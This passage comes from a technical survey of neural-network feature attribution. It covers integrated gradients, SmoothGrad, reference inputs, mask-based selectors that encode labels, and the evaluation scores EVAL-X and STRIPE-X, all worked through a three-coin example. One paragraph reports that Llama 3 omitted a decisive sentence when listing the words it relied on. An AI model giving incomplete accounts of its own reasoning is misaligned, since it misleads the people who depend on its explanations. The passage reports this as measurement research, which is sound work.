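We can check the last entry by following the path to $(1,-1,-1)$, which runs through the points $(\alpha,-\alpha,-\alpha)$. The derivative for $x_1$ is $(1+\alpha)/2$, which averages 0.75, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its score is 0.75. The derivative for $x_2$ is $(1-\alpha)/2$, which averages 0.25, and $x_2$ changes by $-1$, so its score is $-0.25$. The derivative for $x_3$ is $-\alpha$, which averages $-0.5$, and $x_3$ also changes by $-1$, so its score is 0.5. The three scores add up to 1, which equals the change in $f$ from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For the same input, the input-times-gradient scores add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to divide among the features.

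The coin $x_3$ selects $x_1$ in both rows and the prediction is the same, yet the score of $x_3$ rises from zero to a substantial value when $x_2$ flips. This makes sense because changing $x_3$ doesn't change the output when $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree. But explanations are usually judged against the generating rule, by which $x_3$ is relevant in both rows and the zeros are errors.

The 0.25 for $x_2$ in the first row is harder to defend, because the output at that input doesn't depend on $x_2$. The score comes only from points before the end of the path, where $x_3$ has values that a coin flip never produces, such as $-0.5$, and the formula blends $x_1$ with $x_2$.

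Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the total. Suppose we go from zero to $(1,-1,-1)$ by changing one coin at a time and give each coin the change it causes. In the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, the scores are $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and $x_3$ is the most important coin. In the order $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$, they are $(1,0,0)$, and $x_3$ scores 0. Both sets add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles. That is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but it doesn't make 0.5 the true importance of $x_3$.

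### Equal predictions with different gradients

These numbers are specific to one formula for $f$. The coins fix the value of $f$ at only eight points, and many other smooth functions pass through the same eight. For example, $x_3$ in the formula could be replaced with $(3x_3-x_3^3)/2$, which equals $x_3$ at $-1$ and $+1$ but has zero slope at both. The new classifier still gives the right answer for every possible input, but the switch has saturated, so the saliency of $x_3$ is now zero for every input. Replacing $x_3$ with $x_3^3$ instead also leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises the saliency of $x_3$ at $(1,-1,-1)$ from 1 to 3.

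Integrated gradients is less sensitive to this change. With the flattened switch, the scores at $(1,-1,-1)$ are about $(0.81,-0.19,0.38)$, so $x_3$ still ranks second. The scores do differ from the earlier ones, even though the two classifiers are equally accurate on any set of coins.

Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. They have retraining in mind, because it can produce different weights for the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients both meet this requirement. However, two networks compute the same function only if their outputs match on every input, including impossible ones such as a coin flip with value 0.4. Two training runs can agree on all the data and still differ on such inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that matters most for retraining stability.

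### Averaging over noise

Gradients can also vary sharply over distances too small to see. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph slightly towards a noisy copy that looked identical to the eye. The classifier was right at every point along the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their response, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

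$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. The same averaging can be applied to integrated gradients or any other gradient method. Based on visual inspection of 200 random images, the paper judges SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, but acknowledges that there was no known right answer to compare them with. A map that looks coherent to people may still be wrong about the network.

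Averaging gradients before taking absolute values can give different scores from taking absolute values first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the average of absolute gradients isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. In the coin example, at $(1,1,-1)$, signed averaging leaves the gradient at $(1,0,0)$ because positive and negative values cancel. With noise of 0.4, or 20% of the range, absolute averaging gives about $(1,0.16,0.23)$, which happens to rank $x_3$ above $x_2$, as the generating rule does. Two implementations of SmoothGrad could therefore select different features.

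SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the one-feature example at $x=2$, the same noise moves fewer than one copy in a hundred below 1, where the function has a slope, so the averaged gradient is about 0.006. More noise would move more copies below 1, but it would also produce stranger inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies already fall outside the valid range of values. It treats the probability of this, which it measured at up to 12.6%, as a built-in source of noise in the map.

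### What counts as absent

Integrated gradients requires a reference input, which the user has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the classifier's output is close to zero, so that the feature scores add up to roughly the prediction. The reference should also contain no information, which rules out an image of a microscope altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. They suggest a black image for photographs. For text, they set every word vector to zero, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

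Zero can be a poor reference value for a missing feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be in mortal danger, but with a reference of zero, the score for blood sugar is zero because $x_i-x_i'$ is zero. Likewise, the black parts of a killer whale score zero when the reference is a black image. Rescaling the data so that zero is the average moves the problem to patients with average readings.

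The coding of the data can change what the reference represents without anyone noticing. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that reads handwritten digits coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They built a second network for the same digits coded from $-1$ to 0 and adjusted its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical predictions and gradients. With an all-zeros reference, however, integrated gradients gives them different scores, because zero represents black in the first coding and white in the second. Using the darkest pixel value as the reference restores the agreement for this shift, but not for a shift that varies across pixels.

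Images have several alternative baselines, each with a drawback. The valid image furthest from the input never matches it in colour, but it contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, although it seems a natural way to represent missing detail. Random noise can match the input at a few pixels by chance, and those pixels then score zero.

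Averaging the scores over many references, such as inputs drawn from the training data, removes such accidents. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the scores then satisfy a modified form of completeness, in which they add up to the output minus the average output over the references. For the original coin formula, averaging over all eight combinations gives the same scores as the zero reference. Using a single real combination as the reference can give very different scores. If $(1,-1,-1)$ is compared with $(1,-1,1)$, only $x_3$ differs, and it gets a score of 2 while the others get zero.

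*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats such differences as answers to different questions, not as errors. This seems right, since a score of 2 for $x_3$ correctly answers "why is this input in class $+1$ when that one is in class $-1$?" But a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which comparison produced them, so an explanation from integrated gradients is incomplete without its reference.

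### From scores to a list of features

To compare gradient methods with learned masks, one keeps the top $k$ features of each input, usually by absolute score. With $k=2$, integrated gradients selects $x_1$ and $x_3$ for $(1,-1,-1)$ but $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $(1,1,-1)$. Plain saliency leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ tied at zero for the second input, so column order or a rounding error may decide which one is selected.

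A list of the top features by absolute score loses the sign of each score as well as its size. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary. A list of the top pixels would mix edge pixels with interior ones.

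The standard way to rank features globally is to average each feature's absolute score over many inputs. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) do this in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* to compare gradient methods with global feature selection. They count how many of the $p$ truly relevant features appear in the top $p$ and the top $2p$ of the ranking.

Taking absolute values first is necessary. Signed integrated gradients average to zero for all three coins. But the absolute version has its own problem:

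| Coin | Share of inputs where relevant | Mean saliency | Mean absolute integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | one half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | one half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | all | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Integrated gradients ranks the control-flow feature last, even though the generating rule uses it for every input. Saliency also ranks it last, with a score of zero, when the switch is flattened. A global ranking can't show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter for different inputs.

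*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) studied the same averaging with Shapley scores. All ten machine-learning developers in its preliminary interviews used such rankings, and some knew that averaging could hide a feature with a strong effect on only a few people. The paper recommends showing other summaries alongside the average, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest score. The range would help with rare effects but not with the coins, where the ranges for integrated gradients are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and $x_3$ is still last.

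### What the gradient methods leave out

An advantage of gradient methods over L2X and INVASE is that they examine the classifier itself rather than a substitute trained on masked inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. The method gave identical scores to several atoms that were bonded to different neighbours. They then examined the network's design and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it couldn't tell these atoms apart. An explanation learned only from the network's outputs could easily have failed to reveal this fault. However, gradient methods require access to the network's derivatives, which an outsider may not have.

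Gradient methods also have no predictor that could learn to infer the answer from which features were selected. But they aren't optimized to find a sufficient set either, and the formulas for saliency and integrated gradients don't measure whether the top $k$ features together determine the prediction.

Integrated gradients can rank two copies of the same measurement above a feature that adds new information. Suppose a model computes $3u+3v+2w$, where $u$ and $v$ are the same laboratory value entered twice and all three features are either $-1$ or $+1$. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives $u$ and $v$ scores of size 3 and $w$ a score of size 2. These scores correctly describe the model, which uses both copies. But a doctor who sees only the top two features, $u$ and $v$, knows one laboratory value and has to guess $w$. An ideal selector trained to predict the model's output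 from two features would choose one copy and $w$, which together determine the output exactly.

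## Proofs that an accurate model can come with misleading importance

In that example, a selector trained together with its predictor can show at most one feature and still let the predictor be right every time. The model's output has four possible values (8, 4, -4 and -8), and there are four ways to show at most one of the three features. The selector can show nothing when the output is 8, $u$ when it is 4, $v$ when it is -4 and $w$ when it is -8. The predictor can then infer the output from the mask alone. A doctor who gets a prediction of -8 would see $w$ as the whole explanation, although $w$ contributed only -2.

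This is called encoding. The predictor gets the answer from which features the mask shows rather than from their values. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues proved that the objectives of L2X and INVASE reward encoding.

### A code made of masks

Their lemma on encoding covers methods that train the two networks together and penalize each feature shown. It assumes that the features determine the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the predictor can distinguish a hidden feature from every real value. Under these assumptions, the best pair of networks shows at most one feature for any input.

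With $D$ features, $D$ masks show exactly one feature and one more mask shows none, so up to $D+1$ classes can each have their own mask. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the class and output the matching mask, and the predictor can then read the class from the mask. These predictions are perfect, so no other selector-predictor pair can predict better, and a pair that shows two or more features incurs a larger penalty. An image of a handwritten digit in the usual 784-pixel format has 785 such masks, and encoding the ten digits takes only ten of them.

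For the three coins with $\lambda=0.1$, a mask that shows $x_3$ and the coin it points to has a penalty of 0.20 per input. A mask that shows nothing when $y=+1$ and $x_1$ when $y=-1$ has an average penalty of 0.05, and a predictor trained jointly with it is still right every time.

When the features leave the class uncertain, the mask can carry probabilities instead. The number of masks that show at most $j$ features is

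$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i},$$

which for 784 pixels and $j=2$ is 307,721. Each of these masks could stand for a different set of class probabilities, such as 70% for a four and 30% for a nine. For this case Jethani and colleagues prove only that such a code exists, not that it gives the best objective.

L2X selects a fixed number $k$ of features instead of penalising each one, so its objective favours a code when $k$ is too small for a genuine explanation. With $k=1$ on the coins, showing the same coin every time gives at most 75% accuracy, while a code gives 100%. With $k=2$, the correct pair also gives 100%, so the objective favours neither.

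### The missing switch

Another lemma deals with control-flow features, which decide which branch of a decision tree an input follows. It assumes that the data come from such a tree and that the class depends on a different set of features at each leaf, the end of a branch. Jethani and colleagues compare a mask that shows every feature the branch involves, including the control-flow features, with one that shows only the features at the leaf.

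Because no two leaves have the same set, the predictor can identify the leaf from the mask and apply the right formula. The two masks therefore allow equally good predictions, but the one without the control-flow features has a smaller penalty, so its objective is better for any positive $\lambda$.

In the café example, a mask that shows hot chocolate lets the predictor infer that the day was cold, so the selector can leave out the temperature and avoid the penalty for including it. The explanations would then never include the temperature, although the selector depends on it to choose between the cold-day and warm-day drinks.

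The argument doesn't work when both leaves use the same feature. If $y$ equals $x_1$ when $x_3=-1$ and $-x_1$ when $x_3=+1$, a mask that shows $x_1$ doesn't identify the branch. The proof also doesn't establish that the leaf features make the best mask. On the coins, showing only the active coin, the $x_1$ or $x_2$ that $x_3$ selects, scores 0.10. This is better than the 0.20 for the correct pair but worse than the 0.05 for the code that doesn't use the coins' values.

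Both lemmas describe the best possible pair of networks, which training may not reach. To reach it, the selector must be able to classify inputs by itself, and gradient descent must find a code that both networks share. Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE sometimes did select the control-flow feature, which they attributed to incomplete optimisation. If they are right, training INVASE more thoroughly would make its explanations worse. The lemmas also don't determine which code the networks use. Showing $x_1$ for $+1$ and $x_2$ for $-1$ works as well as the reverse, so two training runs could settle on opposite codes.

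### A predictor that never sees the selector's masks

The repair that Jethani and colleagues propose is to train the predictor only on random masks. Their method, REAL-X, keeps a selector and a predictor but gives them separate objectives. The predictor $q_\theta$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\left[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,r)\big)\right],$$

where $r$ is a mask that shows each feature with probability one half, and $m(x,r)$ is the input with a special marker in place of every hidden feature. The selector, with parameters $\beta$, maximises

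$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\beta(x)}\left[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda|s|\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta(x)$ is the distribution from which it draws masks. This is INVASE's objective without the baseline network. The difference is that the selector's masks no longer influence the predictor. The selector still has to learn through yes-or-no draws, and for this REAL-X uses REBAR, an estimator that reduces the noise of the score-function gradient with the help of smoothed masks like those in L2X. One can also finish training the predictor before starting on the selector.

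A random mask carries no information about the class, so the predictor cannot learn to read the class from the mask. It also provably learns the right probabilities. Each of the $2^D$ possible masks is equally likely whatever the input, so the predictor's objective is an average over $2^D$ separate problems, one for each set of visible features. In each problem, the expected log-probability is highest when the prediction equals $F(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given the visible values alone. With such a predictor, the selector in REAL-X minimises the objective shown in the earlier table of eight masks. INVASE's joint training does not guarantee this.

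EVAL-X uses the same idea to score explanations. An experimenter trains a new network, the evaluator, on randomly masked inputs, then tests it on inputs masked by the method being scored. If the evaluator is much less accurate than that method's own predictor, the masks probably encoded the label.

The guarantee holds for an optimal predictor. For a 784-pixel image, a random mask shows 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that shows ten pixels will almost never appear in training, so the predictor has to extrapolate. A common synthetic test has eleven features and therefore only 2,048 possible masks, so training can cover them all many times. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X in that easier setting, where its scores came close to those of 2,048 separately trained networks.

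### Four masks for the coins

The table compares four ways of choosing coins, assuming each predictor is as good as its training allows. Log-loss is cross-entropy averaged over inputs.

| Coins shown | Accuracy, joint training | Accuracy, random masks | Log-loss, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 when y = +1, x2 when y = -1 | 100% | 75% | 0.562 |
| always x1 | 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| only the active coin | 100% | 100% | 0.288 |
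| the active coin and x3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the top row, the mask alone encodes the label. A predictor trained with this selector ignores the coin's value and outputs $+1$ whenever $x_1$ is visible. A predictor trained on random masks can use only the coin's value. It gives $y=+1$ a probability of 3/4 when it is given $x_1=+1$ and 1/4 when it is given $x_1=-1$. Among inputs with $y=+1$, $x_1$ is $+1$ three times in four, so this predictor is right for 75% of them. It is also right for 75% of inputs with $y=-1$, where the mask shows $x_2$.

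The problem is harder to detect when the mask shows only the active coin. That coin always equals $y$, so the random-mask predictor always gives the correct class the higher probability. But that probability is only 3/4, because the predictor has no information about whether $x_3$ points to the visible coin. The log-loss is $-\log(3/4)=0.288$, and adding $x_3$ would reduce it to 0.

Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal that the switch $x_3$ was omitted, and neither does the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often an input from class $+1$ gets a higher predicted probability than an input from class $-1$. Here every input from class $+1$ gets 3/4 and every other input gets 1/4, so the score is perfect. Jethani and colleagues report these two measures for EVAL-X. An experimenter who wants to detect such omissions should report the log-loss as well.

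### Defining encoding

The lemmas describe particular codes but don't define encoding in general. Three years later, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) defined it in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They begin with a selector that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a cold by showing a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. The explanation predicts the diagnosis very well, even though height is not a symptom.

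The definition separates what a reader learns from the visible values from what the reader learns from the choice of features. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 if the selector chose exactly $v$. An explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a).$$

Suppose the mask shows only the active coin, which is $x_1=+1$. Given this value alone, the probability that $y=+1$ is 3/4. It rises to 1 if the reader also knows that the selector chose $x_1$ because it was active, so this mask encodes. Showing $x_3$ as well removes the difference, since the two values already determine the class. A mask that always shows $x_1$ doesn't encode either, because a constant choice can't carry information, but it is a weak explanation because $x_1$ alone leaves the class uncertain.

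Encoding can also use features whose values do point to the right class. In another example from Puli and colleagues, a film review mentions a "terrible" day and a film that was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to identify the review as negative, but then selects "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a negative review on its own. A predictor trained on random masks would confidently give the right answer, but the explanation would still be wrong about which words the answer came from.

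This suggests a way to cheat EVAL-X, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already tried it. One of the paper's two encoding schemes chose words by how strongly they indicate the predicted label, and the resulting explanations passed the EVAL-X test at every length from 10 to 100 words. Someone with access to the evaluator could make even a single encoded word pass the test.

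### How far EVAL-X protects against encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two guarantees a scoring method could offer. Weak detection means an explanation with the best possible score never encodes. Strong detection means every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

They prove that EVAL-X has weak detection when its score is the expected log-probability. The best possible score is what a perfect predictor would get from the complete input. An explanation reaches this score only if its visible values give the same class probabilities as the complete input. Nothing else about the input, including the selector's choice, can then add information about the class.

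This protection disappears when users ask for short explanations, because a limit on the number of features can make the best possible score unattainable. If the mask may show only one coin, the encoding mask that shows the active coin has the best EVAL-X log-loss, 0.288, compared with 0.562 for always showing $x_1$. REAL-X optimises essentially the same score and has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature on a similar problem, it learned to show the active feature without the switch for at least 80% of inputs.

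Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\right].$$

The penalty is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the class, given the visible values. It is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. For the active coin, the uncertainty about $y$ is 0.562 given the coin's value. Learning whether the selector chose that coin reduces it to 0.347 on average, so the mutual information is 0.216. Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 in their experiments, which gives these scores:

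| Coins shown | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| the active coin and x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always x1 | -0.56 | 0 | -0.56 |
| always x3 | -0.69 | 0 | -0.69 |
| only the active coin | -0.29 | 0.22 | -4.60 |
| x1 when y = +1, x2 when y = -1 | -0.56 | 0.56 | -11.81 |

EVAL-X gives the pure code the same score as always showing $x_1$. STRIPE-X distinguishes the two and also provides a fixed threshold for detecting encoding. An explanation without encoding can't score lower than a guess that uses no features, which scores $-0.69$ for two equally likely classes, so any explanation that scores below $-0.69$ must encode.

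The guarantee holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough, and the threshold depends on the explanations being compared. For the active coin, any value above 1.9 would be enough, but a mask that encodes only slightly could need far more than 20. The mutual information also has to be estimated with trained networks, and a large $\alpha$ multiplies their errors.

Strong detection also may not rank explanations as a user would want. In the table, always showing $x_3$ gives no information about the class, yet it scores well above showing the active coin, which is one of the two relevant features. A reader who knows that switches may be missing from the explanation might prefer the active coin, but it would mislead a reader who assumes the explanation is complete.

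Puli and colleagues also applied the STRIPE-X score to explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They gave it reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each and ended with a sentence that either left the adjectives alone or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model to classify each review and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence. The score was $-2.78$, far below the threshold. So an explanation can omit the switch, here the closing sentence, even when it doesn't come from a selector and predictor that were trained together.

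### Preventing leakage by construction

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* has a stricter standard. Its label leakage amounts to the same condition as encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense. It adds feature leakage, which occurs when the choice of features reveals something about the values of the hidden ones:

$$P(x_{\text{hidden}}\mid x_{\text{visible}},\ \text{mask})\neq P(x_{\text{hidden}}\mid x_{\text{visible}}).$$

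The coin example shows that a selection can leak a feature without leaking the label. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, REAL-X can select either that pair or $x_3$ and the active coin with the same objective value. Suppose it selects $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever they agree, and $x_3$ and the active coin otherwise. The selected values always determine the class, so there is no encoding. But a reader who sees $x_1$ and $x_3$ can infer that $x_2$ differs from $x_1$. This inference adds no information about the label, which was already certain, contrary to the paper's argument that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated.

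Its main theorem is that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values that the mask shows, so changing a hidden feature never changes the chance of getting that mask. A selector that shows only the active coin has leakage, because $x_3$ decides the mask but is hidden. Showing $x_3$ along with the active coin removes the leakage.

REAL-X doesn't pass this test in general, because its selector receives the whole input. Training on random masks stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still use hidden features to pick a coin whose value happens to give the right answer, which is how REAL-X could reach 100% accuracy with one coin. In a toy problem with ten binary features, where one can compute the best performance possible without leakage, the trained REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all exceeded that limit.

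The paper's own method, SUWR, selects features in steps, starting with none visible. At each step, a network receives only the features selected so far and either stops or adds more. It can't remove any. A feature that stays hidden to the end has therefore never influenced a decision. In the coin example, SUWR could always reveal $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ or $x_2$ depending on the value of $x_3$, and stop.

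The first choice has to be blind if the selector can show only one feature and every combination of values can occur, even though the method is supposed to treat each input separately. Suppose the chance of showing $x_1$ depended on the value of $x_1$. The chances must add up to 1, so the chance of showing some other coin would also depend on $x_1$, which would then be hidden. A leak-free selector that shows one coin must therefore use the same probabilities for every input, and it can't support better than 75% accuracy.

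The paper conjectures that, when every combination of values can occur, all leak-free selectors have SUWR's step-by-step form. Three coins arranged in a circle, so that $x_1$ follows $x_3$, give a counterexample. Unless all three agree, a $+1$ directly follows a $-1$ in exactly one place. The selector shows those two coins, or all three if they agree. The visible pair determines the mask, and the hidden coin could still be either value, so nothing leaks. But the three possible pairs have no coin in common, so no coin could be the first choice, which SUWR makes before seeing any values. Step-by-step selection is therefore sufficient to avoid leakage, but not necessary.

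### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Gradient methods have no selector that could learn a code, but a highly accurate classifier can still have misleading gradients. The previous section changed the slope at $x_3$ by altering the coin formula between the values a real coin can take. A simpler change alters the gradients but keeps the classifier's probabilities the same for every input, including inputs that cannot occur.

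Most classifiers compute one number per class, called a logit, and turn these numbers into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $\exp g(x)$, which cancels, so the probabilities, the training loss and the loss's gradients stay the same. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the input changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything.

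A coin classifier with logits $3f(x)$ for class $+1$ and $-3f(x)$ for class $-1$, where $f$ is the original coin formula, gives class $+1$ a probability of 0.998 on the input $(1,1,-1)$. The gradient of that class's logit is $(3,0,0)$, so saliency correctly ranks $x_1$ first. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits leaves the probability at 0.998 but changes the gradient to $(3,10,0)$. Saliency then ranks $x_2$ first, although flipping that coin would not change the probability.

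Integrated gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit. With a reference input of zero, the scores go from $(2.25,0.75,0)$ to $(2.25,10.75,0)$. They still satisfy completeness, because the logit has risen from 3 to 13. Implementation invariance doesn't rule out this change either, because the two networks compute the same probabilities but different logits.

This matters because Simonyan and colleagues, like many who came after them, used the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that neither a logit nor its gradient has meaning on its own. One can avoid the problem by explaining the logarithm of the probability instead, whose gradient is

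$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j.$$

Any function added to all the logits drops out because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of the difference between two logits is also unaffected, and is $(6,0,0)$ for the coins before and after the change. The gradient of the probability does not change either. For this input, its value at $x_1$ is only 0.015 because the probability has saturated, but the ranking of the coins is correct.

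Working with probabilities removes the arbitrary function, but it doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 100. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that two models can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients.

Adding $10x_2$ to the logits is an artificial change, and saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers usually show something recognisable. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the common part of the logits isn't arbitrary in practice, since the loss doesn't determine it. They suggest that a classifier's logits also work as a rough model of what images in each class look like. When they trained networks to make that implicit model more realistic, the gradient maps became more structured, and training in the opposite direction made them worse.

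If they are right, a clear saliency map may show what makes an image typical of a class rather than what distinguishes that class from others. Fur, for example, makes an image more typical of cats, so it could stand out in the gradient of the cat logit even though it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used four image benchmarks to test the assumption that large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes. They concluded that this assumption can fail badly for normally trained models.

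### What complete scores cannot reveal

Integrated gradients avoids the arbitrary function when it explains a probability, but it still can't answer some of the questions people use it for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for every method that is both complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and Shapley scores. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

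Suppose a bank's model approves a loan applicant with a probability that depends only on income. The probability is 0.2 at the reference income of 20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of 60,000. By completeness, the score for income must equal the whole change in output, 0.4.

Two very different models can fit this description. In the steady model, the probability rises by 0.01 for every 1,000 of income. In the peaked model, it climbs to 0.7 at an income of 50,000 and then falls by 0.01 per 1,000, perhaps because the bank has a different product for richer customers. Both models give this applicant 0.6, and both give income a score of 0.4. If the applicant gets a raise of 5,000, the probability rises to 0.65 in the steady model but falls to 0.55 in the peaked one. The applicant therefore can't tell from the positive score for income whether earning more would help.

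Bilodeau and colleagues frame this as hypothesis testing, where a rule uses the scores to decide whether a raise would help. Because the two models have identical scores, any such rule must give "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is therefore right with probability $p$ for the steady model, where a raise helps, and $1-p$ for the peaked one, where it doesn't. These two probabilities add up to 1 for every rule, just as they would for guessing without the scores.

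The same argument works with more features, because adding any function of the other features to both models changes their scores equally, by linearity. Shapley scores compare the applicant with a whole population, so for them the peaked model needs a slightly different shape to make its average over the population match as well.

The argument requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, and neural networks easily meet this condition. The input must also be far enough from the reference for the peaked model to make up for its fall near 60,000 by rising faster earlier on. A linear model can't do this because its slope is constant. Dividing its score for income by the change in income from the reference gives exactly that slope, so the score does show what a raise would do.

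The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. At 60,000 the gradient is positive for the steady model and negative for the peaked one, so it gives the right answer for a small enough raise. How small depends on the model, because the curve could turn again at 61,000. The theorem doesn't cover L2X or INVASE either, because they output sets of features rather than scores with a meaningful sum.

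Complete scores still have some uses. They correctly divide the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference. They can also point to something worth investigating, like the identical atom scores that led Sundararajan and colleagues to a design fault, provided that somebody then examines the model directly. But the theorem rules out relying on the scores alone to predict how the model would respond to a change. This is a serious restriction for a bank that has to tell applicants what would improve their chances, or a hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray classifier depends on a watermark.

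The theorem considers the worst case, and accurate models may vary less than the proof allows when data are plentiful. For example, if the training data contain many applicants who earn 65,000, the two loan models can't both fit them well. Data constrain the model less for images or patient records with hundreds of features, where most changed inputs lie far from any training example. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem the theorem describes also appears in neural networks trained on real data.

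They also prove that simply rerunning the model on changed inputs can do better than integrated gradients or Shapley scores. For the loan applicant, this means running the model again with an income of 65,000. The user has to specify which changes matter and how large they are, but no score could answer the user's question without that information either. These checks also take a lot of computation when many features can change together.

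### Features that duplicate each other

Retraining can also change which feature ranks first when features are collinear, meaning that some can be calculated from others by a linear formula. In the example of the laboratory value entered twice, the models $3u+3v+2w$, $6u+2w$ and $6v+2w$ give identical predictions for every real patient, because $u$ and $v$ are always equal. Training could end at any of them, so a ranking that is true to each model could put $u$ first in one run and $v$ first in the next.

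In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. Completeness here can't be the property that integrated gradients has, because a ranking has no amounts to add up. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers, but they checked it with 305 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That makes an error in the deductions unlikely, though Lean can't check whether the definitions match what a user means by a faithful ranking.

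They propose averaging Shapley scores over many trained models. If the training runs favour the two copies of the laboratory value equally often, their average scores approach a tie, and the ranking no longer depends on the random seed. A tie is sensible for somebody who wants to know what the data support, but for a doctor asking about a prediction from the model $6u+2w$, it would give half the credit to an entry that the model does not use.

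## Experiments in which the relevant features are known

Synthetic data let researchers check whether trained networks fail in the ways that the lemmas about L2X and INVASE describe. Because the researchers write the rule that determines the labels from the features, they know which features are relevant for each input and can count how many of them a method finds.

### L2X and the median rank

Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X in 2018 on four such rules. Each input has ten features, nearly all drawn from a standard normal distribution. A formula gives the odds of class 1, and the label is drawn at random with those odds.

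In the XOR problem the odds are $\exp(x_1x_2)$. Class 1 is more likely when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and neither feature is any use alone. In the "orange skin" problem the odds are $\exp(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4)$, which grow with distance from the centre. The additive problem also uses four features, with odds

$$\exp\{-100\sin(2x_1)+2|x_2|+x_3+e^{-x_4}\}.$$

In the last problem, the first feature is drawn from one of two normal distributions, centred on $-3$ and $+3$. The orange-skin rule on $x_2$ to $x_5$ applies when it comes from one distribution, and the additive rule on $x_6$ to $x_9$ applies when it comes from the other.

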